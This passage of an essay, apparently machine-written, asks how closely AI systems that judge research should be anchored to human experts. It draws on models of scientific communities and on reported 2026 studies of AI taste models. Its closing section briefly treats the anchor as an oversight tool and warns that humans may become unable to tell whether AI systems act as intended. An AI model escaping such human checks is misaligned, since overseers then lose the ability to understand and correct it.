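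*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) expressed this idea mathematically. In one example, many chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. They all agree that a person is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so everyone uses X-rays. If that method doesn't work for this molecule, they never find the structure.

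To calculate a better division, Kitcher needed a formula for how a method's chance of success rises with the number of people using it. In one version, each extra person adds less than the one before, and the chance of success with *n* people is

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where *p* is the chance of success with unlimited people and *k* describes how quickly extra people help. Suppose there are 20 chemists, *p* is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for models, and *k* is 0.1. For simplicity, only one of the methods can work. A chemist working alone has a 5.7% chance with X-rays and 2.9% with models, so X-rays are the obvious choice. The group's chances look different:

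| Chemists using X-rays | Chemists building models | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 52% |
| 18 | 2 | 56% |
| 13 | 7 | 59% |

The group does best if seven people use the method that all 20 consider worse. All 20 can be right about which method is better and still divide their work between the two.

Kitcher thought self-interest might produce some of this division. If everyone who used the successful method had an equal chance of winning a prize for it, some chemists would leave the crowded method for one with fewer rivals. With the numbers above, two would switch and the rest would stay (the middle row of the table), so ambition would help, but not enough.

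In Kitcher's other version, extra people add little to a method at first and much more once enough people are working on it. Ambition may not help here, because the first person to switch may gain nothing. Kitcher suggested that the head of a laboratory could solve this by moving all the graduate students at once. The students' dependence on a mentor, though it looks like a weakness in each of them, could then let the community try a method that no independent researcher would risk.

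Kitcher also defended a few people who held on to unpopular theories. Joseph Priestley was probably unreasonable to keep rejecting Lavoisier's chemistry, but it did chemistry no harm that somebody gave the old theory every chance. The geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing the idea of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when the evidence seemed to be strongly against it. Kitcher judged this better for geology than if everyone had given up. These cases were chosen with hindsight, though, and for every du Toit, many others may have spent their careers on theories that were never revived.

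### When stubbornness helps

In 1954, a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there. Most researchers then abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers and concentrated on stomach acid. But Palmer had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacterium well. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for it. It was sensible for researchers to believe such a large and careful study, but because nearly all of them did, few were left to discover the mistake.

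Zollman's simulations reproduce this problem. In one version, simulated scientists choose between two methods, one of which works 50% of the time and the other 49.9%. In each round they make 1,000 attempts with whichever method looks better and update their estimates from their own results and those of their contacts. If everyone sees everyone else's results, an unlucky run with the better method can persuade the whole group to drop it, and after that nobody collects the results that would correct the mistake. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, although it takes longer to agree.

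Making the scientists stubborn can have a similar effect. In the original simulations, their initial beliefs were so weak that a single round of results outweighed them. When those beliefs carried as much weight as about seven rounds of one person's results, on average, the pattern reversed. Groups that shared everything became the most reliable, because some members kept using the better method after a bad run and everyone else saw their later results. Groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected did badly, because too little evidence reached people who needed a lot of it to change their minds.

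*In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More* (2015) repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings and found that his results did not hold when the success rates or the community's size changed. Zollman now says that diversity matters mainly when problems are difficult, because people can solve easy ones by themselves. Telling a 50% success rate from a 49.9% one, for example, is extremely difficult. There is some experimental support for this. When volunteers in small networks worked on difficult search problems, limiting what they could see of others' solutions sometimes improved the group's performance.

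The case for temporary diversity seems stronger than the case for any particular way of producing it. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that stubbornness, imperfect communication and sparse networks all help in the same way, by keeping several solutions under consideration while a group decides. The diversity has to be temporary because a group that never agrees hasn't solved its problem.

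### One researcher and many

These models explain why the best anchor for one researcher can be wrong for a community. A researcher who tries an unpromising method usually bears the loss alone, while everyone benefits from knowing the result. Zollman compares exploration to a public good, like street lighting, which people tend to underfund if each pays only for what they personally need. The student who pools the mentor's 20 projects with five new ones gets the best available estimate, but if every student in the field makes the same calculation from the same data, they will all choose the same projects.

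Making everyone more stubborn worked in the simulations partly because the scientists began with different beliefs. If all of them had strongly believed that the better method was hopeless, nobody would have tried it, so there would have been no results to share. A strong anchor can therefore keep a community from changing its mind too quickly, but only if its members don't all have the same one.

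Researchers could differ in how closely they follow others, as well as in what they believe. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) presents a model in which mavericks made the followers around them more productive, and a mixture of the two was ideal for many kinds of research. Researchers could also differ in their standards for a good result. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* finds that even moderate disagreement about those standards can, under certain conditions, lead scientists to results they find more satisfying. An inverted U like the one for mentees' distance from their mentors can't show which mixture of researchers is best, because it compares individuals and not communities.

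The 20 chemists could also divide the work at random. If each chose X-rays with a probability of 65% and models with a probability of 35%, on average 13 would use X-rays and seven would use models. The AI formula produces random choices like these, and a suitable reference and β would give exactly those probabilities. It would be a poor policy for a chemist working alone, who would about a third of the time choose the method that is half as likely to work.

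## What does the human evidence suggest for anchoring AI research judgment?

Researchers who train AI models to judge research have to decide whose judgment the models should learn. In 2026, different teams tried using the judgment of the scientific community as a whole, of journal editors and reviewers, and of individual scientists.

Tong and colleagues used the community's citations to train models to judge papers. From 2.1 million papers they built 720,341 pairs, each matched by field and period, and rewarded the models for picking the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. They then tested the models on 1,000 other pairs. They showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised one model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The trained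 model did just as well on papers that came out after the training data ended.

They also used a smaller judge of this kind to reward another model for proposing follow-up ideas. A panel of three AI models preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained version's 81.5% of the time, but nobody carried out the proposed research.

Their training penalized the model for moving away from a reference version of itself. Human judgment came in mainly through the reward. In this kind of training, weakening the penalty lets the model move closer to what scientists cite, so it doesn't make the model independent of human opinion.

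Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations take years to arrive and depend partly on authors' networks and the journal's prestige. They trained models on publication decisions instead. With experts' help, they sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers. They reduced each article to a short pitch containing only its research question and theoretical framing, then trained models to predict its journal's tier from the pitch.

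Random guessing would again score 25%. The best model for each field scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology. In management, the best model scored 59.2%. Gong and colleagues also tested 48 journal editors and editorial board members in management, who averaged 36.2% individually and scored 41.6% by majority vote, leaving out ties. Eleven leading AI models without the special training averaged 31.1%.

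The correct answer was the journal's tier, which also depends on methods and results that the pitches left out. The model had learned which kinds of idea tend to end up in which journals, and it may have learned the journals' biases too. So the result doesn't mean that a small model judges management research better than journal editors do.

In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (October 2026), Fan, Wang and colleagues tried to learn the taste of individual quantum researchers. Their system scores each proposal on six criteria, such as novelty and depth, and weights the scores to predict which of two proposals someone will prefer. To improve the scoring and the general weights, they showed a "teacher" model what happened after each proposal, including later papers and citations. The teacher used this information to correct the instructions of a "student"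 model that saw only the proposal. Seven researchers then compared 15 pairs of proposals each, and the system adjusted the weights to each person.

On ten further pairs per researcher, 70 in all, the system scored 0.693 out of 1. The score is the share of correct predictions, weighted by how confident the researcher was. The next best method scored 0.642. The general version of the system had already scored 0.680 before using any feedback from the individual researchers. The improvement from personal feedback therefore amounts to roughly one pair, and the lead over the next best method to three or four.

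### How close is AI judgment to human judgment?

Models without such training often disagree with researchers. In *TASTE*, a test from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60% of the 92 pairs, while Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would have been right on 77%. Almost all the other models did no better than chance, although with so few pairs each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points.

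The gap was larger when models had to come up with research ideas themselves. In *IdeaTaste* (November 2026), six models searched the literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers compared these with papers people published in the same areas between January and August 2026. They defined the human level by comparing the 2026 papers with one another. The models reached about 26% of this level in matching the papers' citations and 18% in matching their ideas.

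Human papers seldom share specific ideas either. They scored only 11 to 14% against one another, so 18% of the human level is a score of about 2%. People also had an advantage, since someone writing in August could respond to a paper from March. Four of the models may have seen some of the 2026 papers in training, but they matched fewer human ideas than the two older models.

Eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 human papers, without being told which were which, to test whether a low match meant that the models had found good directions people had overlooked. Proposals that matched a human paper scored 15 points lower than those papers for expected success, on a 100-point scale. Proposals that matched no human paper did worst, scoring 26 points lower than human papers without a match. The researchers concluded that the unmatched proposals were mostly weaker ideas rather than missed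 opportunities.

That conclusion is plausible but goes a little too far. Both groups of proposals trailed the human papers by the same 11 points in overall rating. The reviewers labelled the AI proposals as AI-written 86% of the time, so the test was not really blind. They were also only predicting success, and people may expect an approach to fail just because it is unfamiliar.

Across models, agreement with people was a poor guide to quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas and received the lowest ratings, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few and received the highest. Making a system's choices more like those of people therefore won't necessarily improve its proposals.

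### Crowded topics

A system can also end up on the same topics as everyone else without being anchored to human experts. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; final version in *Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, about 311,000 of which used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations, but the AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues used a language model to place papers in an abstract space where similar papers lie close together, and samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less of that space than samples of other papers.

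The researchers' best explanation for which topics scientists used AI on was the availability of data. A topic's popularity and funding had almost no relation to whether scientists used AI on it. A University of Chicago summary repeats the study's phrase "lonely crowds" to describe the result, in which many people work on the same popular topic but interact less with one another's work.

The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole narrowed by that much. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. A language model may also rate papers that use neural networks as similar, whatever their topic. Most of the AI papers used older machine-learning methods on problems that people had chosen, so the study is weak evidence about the research judgment of AI systems.

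In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) found a more favourable result by looking at individual papers. Among more than a million publications, those that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth for creativity, measured by combining novelty with citations. Both results can be true, because papers can be individually unusual and still be concentrated in fewer areas.

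Hao and colleagues found that AI papers received nearly twice as many citations a year as other papers. A system rewarded for citations would therefore have good reason to choose already popular topics with large datasets, so replacing its anchor to human experts with that reward might make its choices less varied.

### The exponent that was not 2

The opposite risk is trusting what experts expect, as in the case of matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the usual way to multiply two tables with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about n³ steps. Computer scientists had reduced the exponent from 3 to below 2.4. It can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries to write down. IFLScience reported that most experts thought the exponent would turn out to be 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) attributed opinions about this to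 "a sense of how the world should be".

In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method for matrix multiplication with an exponent of 9/4 (2.25). *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) soon explained the method and gave an explicit version. On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the proof. For tables with 100 rows and columns, ignoring constant factors, multiplying them takes about a million steps with an exponent of 3, 63,000 with 2.4, 32,000 with 9/4 and 10,000 with 2.

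The experts had rightly treated the question as important for more than fifty years, and they were right that much faster methods could be found. But most expected the improvement to continue to 2, and the November proof puts the limit at 9/4. A researcher who is sure that the answer is 2 will look for faster methods and has little reason to spend a year trying to prove that they don't exist.

An AI system closely anchored to what experts expected to be true would probably have neglected the November proof too. One anchored to which questions they considered important would have started on the problem immediately. But this is a single case, and it is famous because the experts were wrong. Cases where a system ignores expert opinion and wastes its effort get much less attention.

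### Anchor firmly at first, then loosen

The most successful mentees usually began near their mentor's research and moved outwards over many years. The equivalent for an AI system would be a heavy penalty at the start of training and a lighter one as its own results come in.

An expert's opinion should count for less as reliable results accumulate. This follows from the probability theory of pooling evidence, assuming the results measure the right thing. The career studies support it less strongly because they couldn't show that moving away caused success.

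It also assumes that the system has results of its own. The models that learned from citations and journal tiers had none, because they never carried out a project. Training them for longer improves their estimates of what people cite or publish, but that is no reason to trust them over people.

Developers should therefore loosen an anchor based on how many of a system's results have been checked, not on how long it has trained. A schedule based on training steps would loosen the anchor at the same rate for a mathematics system, which might check thousands of proofs in a week, and an ecology system, which might wait a year for the results of a single field season.

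Results from one kind of project may also be weak evidence about another. In Kanke's study, AI agents ran hundreds of experiments, but each experiment had to finish within 45 minutes. A system with such a record might deserve considerable freedom to choose the next short experiment but very little to choose a three-year programme.

The starting point may matter for a long time. Fan and colleagues replaced their general version with three other AI judges and gave each the same 15 comparisons per researcher. The final scores ranged from 0.583 to 0.667, compared with 0.693 for their own version. Fifteen comparisons is very little feedback, so this doesn't show that a poor start is permanent, but it suggests that developers who plan to loosen the anchor later still need to choose it carefully.

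### Keep the standards and free the topics

Students can keep a mentor's standards of evidence while leaving the mentor's subject, and the best mentees seem to have done something like this. The matrix multiplication proof is similar in one way, because it offers the kind of evidence mathematicians demand for a conclusion most experts did not expect.

AI systems may copy a researcher's topics more easily than the researcher's standards. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of researchers' preferences, the models often just checked whether a proposal used techniques that a particular researcher liked, without identifying why the researcher thought some proposals were better. Similarly, a student might take up fruit flies because a mentor studies them but never learn to demand that a second method confirm a result.

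Training a model in one field and testing it in another can show how much of its judgment goes beyond topics. When Tong and colleagues trained a model on computer science papers alone, its accuracy in physics rose by 6.5 points, compared with 16.8 when they also included physics papers. Gong and colleagues' largest model scored 30 points above chance in management, its training field, and about 13 points above chance in the other seven fields. In both cases, roughly two fifths of the benefit carried over to other fields.

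However, what carries over could be a habit of rewarding confident writing rather than a standard of good research. Gong and colleagues partly tested this by cutting the management pitches down to short statements of the idea. Their largest model fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but a small one fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so the small model must have relied heavily on how the full pitches presented the ideas.

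Developers could try to anchor standards more directly. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals, labelled with conference reviewers' scores for the papers' soundness, which were given separately from judgments of their other merits. A developer could anchor a system closely to judgments like these and use other feedback to guide its choice of subject.

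*IdeaTaste* gives another reason to focus on how research is done. The models' proposals matched human papers far more often in their problems and motivations than in their approaches or detailed plans. Human papers show the same pattern when compared with each other, but for at least one model the gap remained after allowing for this. A system that can already find a reasonable problem may need more help turning it into a workable project.

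But standards can be wrong, and a system anchored to a mistaken standard would have as much trouble noticing the mistake as a student does. Gong and colleagues similarly warn that models trained on publication records may learn to favor incremental work and the dominant school of thought. It would be safer to anchor a system to standards that have held up in replications than to everything reviewers now accept.

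### Loosen faster when a field shifts

After neural networks took over machine learning, researchers who stayed closest to their earlier work wrote papers that ranked lower by citations. An AI system anchored to those researchers would presumably have had the same problem, so it seems sensible to weaken the anchor when a field changes.

It's hard to know when to weaken the anchor. In machine learning, the penalty for staying put took about three years to appear. When Soviet mathematics reached the rest of the world, it favoured specialists who already knew their subject well. A developer who weakened the anchor at every sign of change would have been right in machine learning and wrong in mathematics.

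Excitement about a topic is also a poor reason to relax the anchor. A system that does so whenever a topic suddenly attracts many papers will follow fashions and may add to them. A better reason is a run of checked results that contradict the experts' predictions. The student who doubted whether a mentor's record still applied relied on the same signal.

A proof can settle the matter in a day. Before 24 November, it was reasonable to expect that the exponent would be 2, but anyone who has since accepted the proof has to abandon that expectation completely. That doesn't give them the same reason to distrust those experts about which other problems in computer science are important. An AI's judgment should therefore be anchored less strongly to experts on the questions where they have been wrong. A single setting for the whole system can't do this, because lowering it would weaken the experts'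 influence on every question.

### Use many anchors

Experts often disagree, so the choice of expert matters. In Baig and colleagues' study, researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs before discussing the safety proposals, barely above the 50% expected by chance. In Fan and colleagues' study, two researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs of proposals.

Averaging the judgments of such experts can hide a useful disagreement. Suppose that three of five experts would develop a new theory and two would build a better instrument. A system that always follows the majority will work on the theory, and so will every copy of it. If five systems were each anchored to a different expert, three would work on the theory and two on the instrument. The models of scientific communities show why this split can be better even if the theory is the more promising project. Studies of what happened after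 star scientists died also suggest this, since outsiders with different backgrounds moved into their fields and wrote highly cited papers.

However, some disagreement is just error. Baig and colleagues found that researchers sometimes differed because one of them had misread a proposal. After they discussed the proposals in pairs, agreement rose to 68% where they felt strongly confident. Anchoring five systems to five people's first impressions would preserve their misreadings along with their real differences. It would be better to let the experts talk first and keep the disagreements that remain.

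Many judgments combined can also be better than any one of them. In Gong and colleagues' study, individual editors agreed very little about the pitches, but the publication record combines thousands of such decisions and was consistent enough for a model to learn from. The models and the editors also made different mistakes. On the 89 pitches where the editors' vote produced a clear winner, the vote, a pair of models, or both were right 77.5% of the time, about what we would expect if their errors were unrelated. This is a reason to consult both, although nobody can know in advance which one to believe.

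Making AI systems differ is fairly easy, but making the differences valuable is much harder. In *IdeaTaste*, one model's proposals on machine learning systems scored 17 out of 100 for diversity of ideas when the model chose freely. When the researchers assigned topics and let agents see earlier proposals, the score rose to 53, compared with 85 for human papers. The proposals' match with human ideas rose only from 1.4% to 2.3%. Matching human ideas isn't the same as quality, but these results show no sign that variety alone improved the model's judgment.

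### Refresh the anchor

Fields change partly because new people arrive, and developers can produce a similar change in an AI system by replacing its old expert judgments with recent ones. Gong and colleagues tested this by training two versions of the same model, one on management papers from 2015 to 2020 and the other on more recent papers. On pitches from articles published after June 2025, the version trained on older papers scored 46.7% and the version trained on recent papers scored 58.3%.

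Some of that gap may have arisen because the older version had fewer examples, 3,368 instead of 4,479. It also predicted the top tier about 50% too often. Gong and colleagues think that journals had become more selective but still judged papers by much the same criteria. If so, refreshing the anchor mainly corrected overly generous grading, and the older version might still have ranked the pitches in roughly the right order.

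Anchoring AI judgment to more recent papers does not necessarily make it more independent. As more scientists use AI to choose and write up their research, recent papers will increasingly reflect the preferences of earlier AI systems. Ding, Lawson and Shapira cite evidence that AI-assisted grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health are more likely to win funding but less distinct from earlier research. A model trained on the resulting papers could reproduce earlier models' preferences as if they were the field's current opinion, with models copying one another while nobody checks what works.

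Developers could reduce the risk by asking some experts to judge proposals without help from AI, and by giving extra weight to judgments that later proofs or replications have supported. They should also keep the old anchor for comparison. If a project is rated differently under the old and new anchors, they can ask whether the field has learned something or only changed its habits.

### Careers, copies and citations

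Many of the pressures on scientists don't apply to a model. It doesn't need a grant, can't lose a job for supporting an unpopular theory, and hasn't spent thirty years building a reputation on one method. It also can't lose credit to a mentor by staying close or lose the mentor's contacts by moving away, so there's no reason to expect its best distance from human experts to match a scientist's best distance from a mentor. But the people who train models do have careers and reputations, and they could pass on their caution through the anchor they choose.

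Human mentors also make their mistakes more or less separately. Suppose that ten laboratories consider the same good idea, and that each asks a different adviser who has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If the advisers' errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten reject it is

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

or about six in a million. If all ten laboratories ask the same AI system and it gives each of them the same answer, the chance is 30%. Real advisers have often trained together and share some of their mistakes, so the true contrast is smaller. But even the most influential mentor has never advised thousands of laboratories at once. The eminent scientists whose presence seems to have discouraged outsiders each dominated only a few small subfields, and they eventually died. A widely used model could have a similar effect across many fields, and developers could go on copying its preferences into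 new models.

The comparison with a career also assumes that expert opinion and results are separate, so that one can correct the other. But citations are both, and they evidently have a lot in common with reviewers' opinions. After Tong and colleagues trained their model on citations, it correctly picked which of two conference submissions reviewers had scored higher 88.5% of the time, which is more often than it was right about citations themselves.

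If a developer anchors a system to expert ratings and then gradually replaces them with citations, the system may therefore appear to be learning from results while it moves from one human opinion to another. Relying less on expert ratings makes most sense where new evidence could contradict everybody, as the proof about the exponent did.

### Testing anchor strength directly

Developers can train several versions of one AI system that differ only in how strongly they are anchored to expert judgment. The career studies had to rely on deaths, dismissals and statistical controls because researchers can't set how much of a mentor's judgment a student adopts.

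They could then give every version the same 200 possible projects and ask each to choose 20. To compare the choices fairly, they would have to carry out all 200, including those that every version rejected. Otherwise they would not learn which good projects the strongly anchored versions had missed. Running every project is feasible for short computer experiments, as Kanke showed, but far too expensive for clinical trials.

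Several weakly anchored copies might do better as a group even if each did worse alone, so developers would have to test groups as well as single systems. The results would apply only to the kind of project they tested. Still, developers would learn more about how strongly to anchor an AI system from a few such experiments than from another study of mentors.

### Keeping an anchor for safety

These lessons all assume that an anchor is meant to improve research. Developers might also want one to help them understand and control what a system is doing. Anthropic points out that if models start producing millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow, it could become very hard to tell whether the models are acting as intended. The same could happen with a research programme whose purpose no human expert can see.

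The studies of scientists' careers don't address this, because they measure success by papers, citations and prizes. A mentor whose student moves into an unfamiliar subject may no longer be able to follow the student's work, but this is rarely dangerous, and other scientists can usually follow the work.

If oversight is the reason for the anchor, good results alone don't justify loosening it. Even a system that chose better projects than any human expert might need to stay close to human judgment until people had another way to check its work. That would mean giving up some discoveries, and how many to give up depends on how much harm an unchecked system could do.

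Anchoring research judgment to human experts is also a rather weak safeguard. A system could share an experienced biologist's sense of which questions matter and still answer one of them recklessly. Requiring a person to approve each project and limiting what the system can do without permission address that danger more directly. With those controls in place, developers could give the system more freedom in what it proposes, because a strange proposal does no harm until somebody carries it out.
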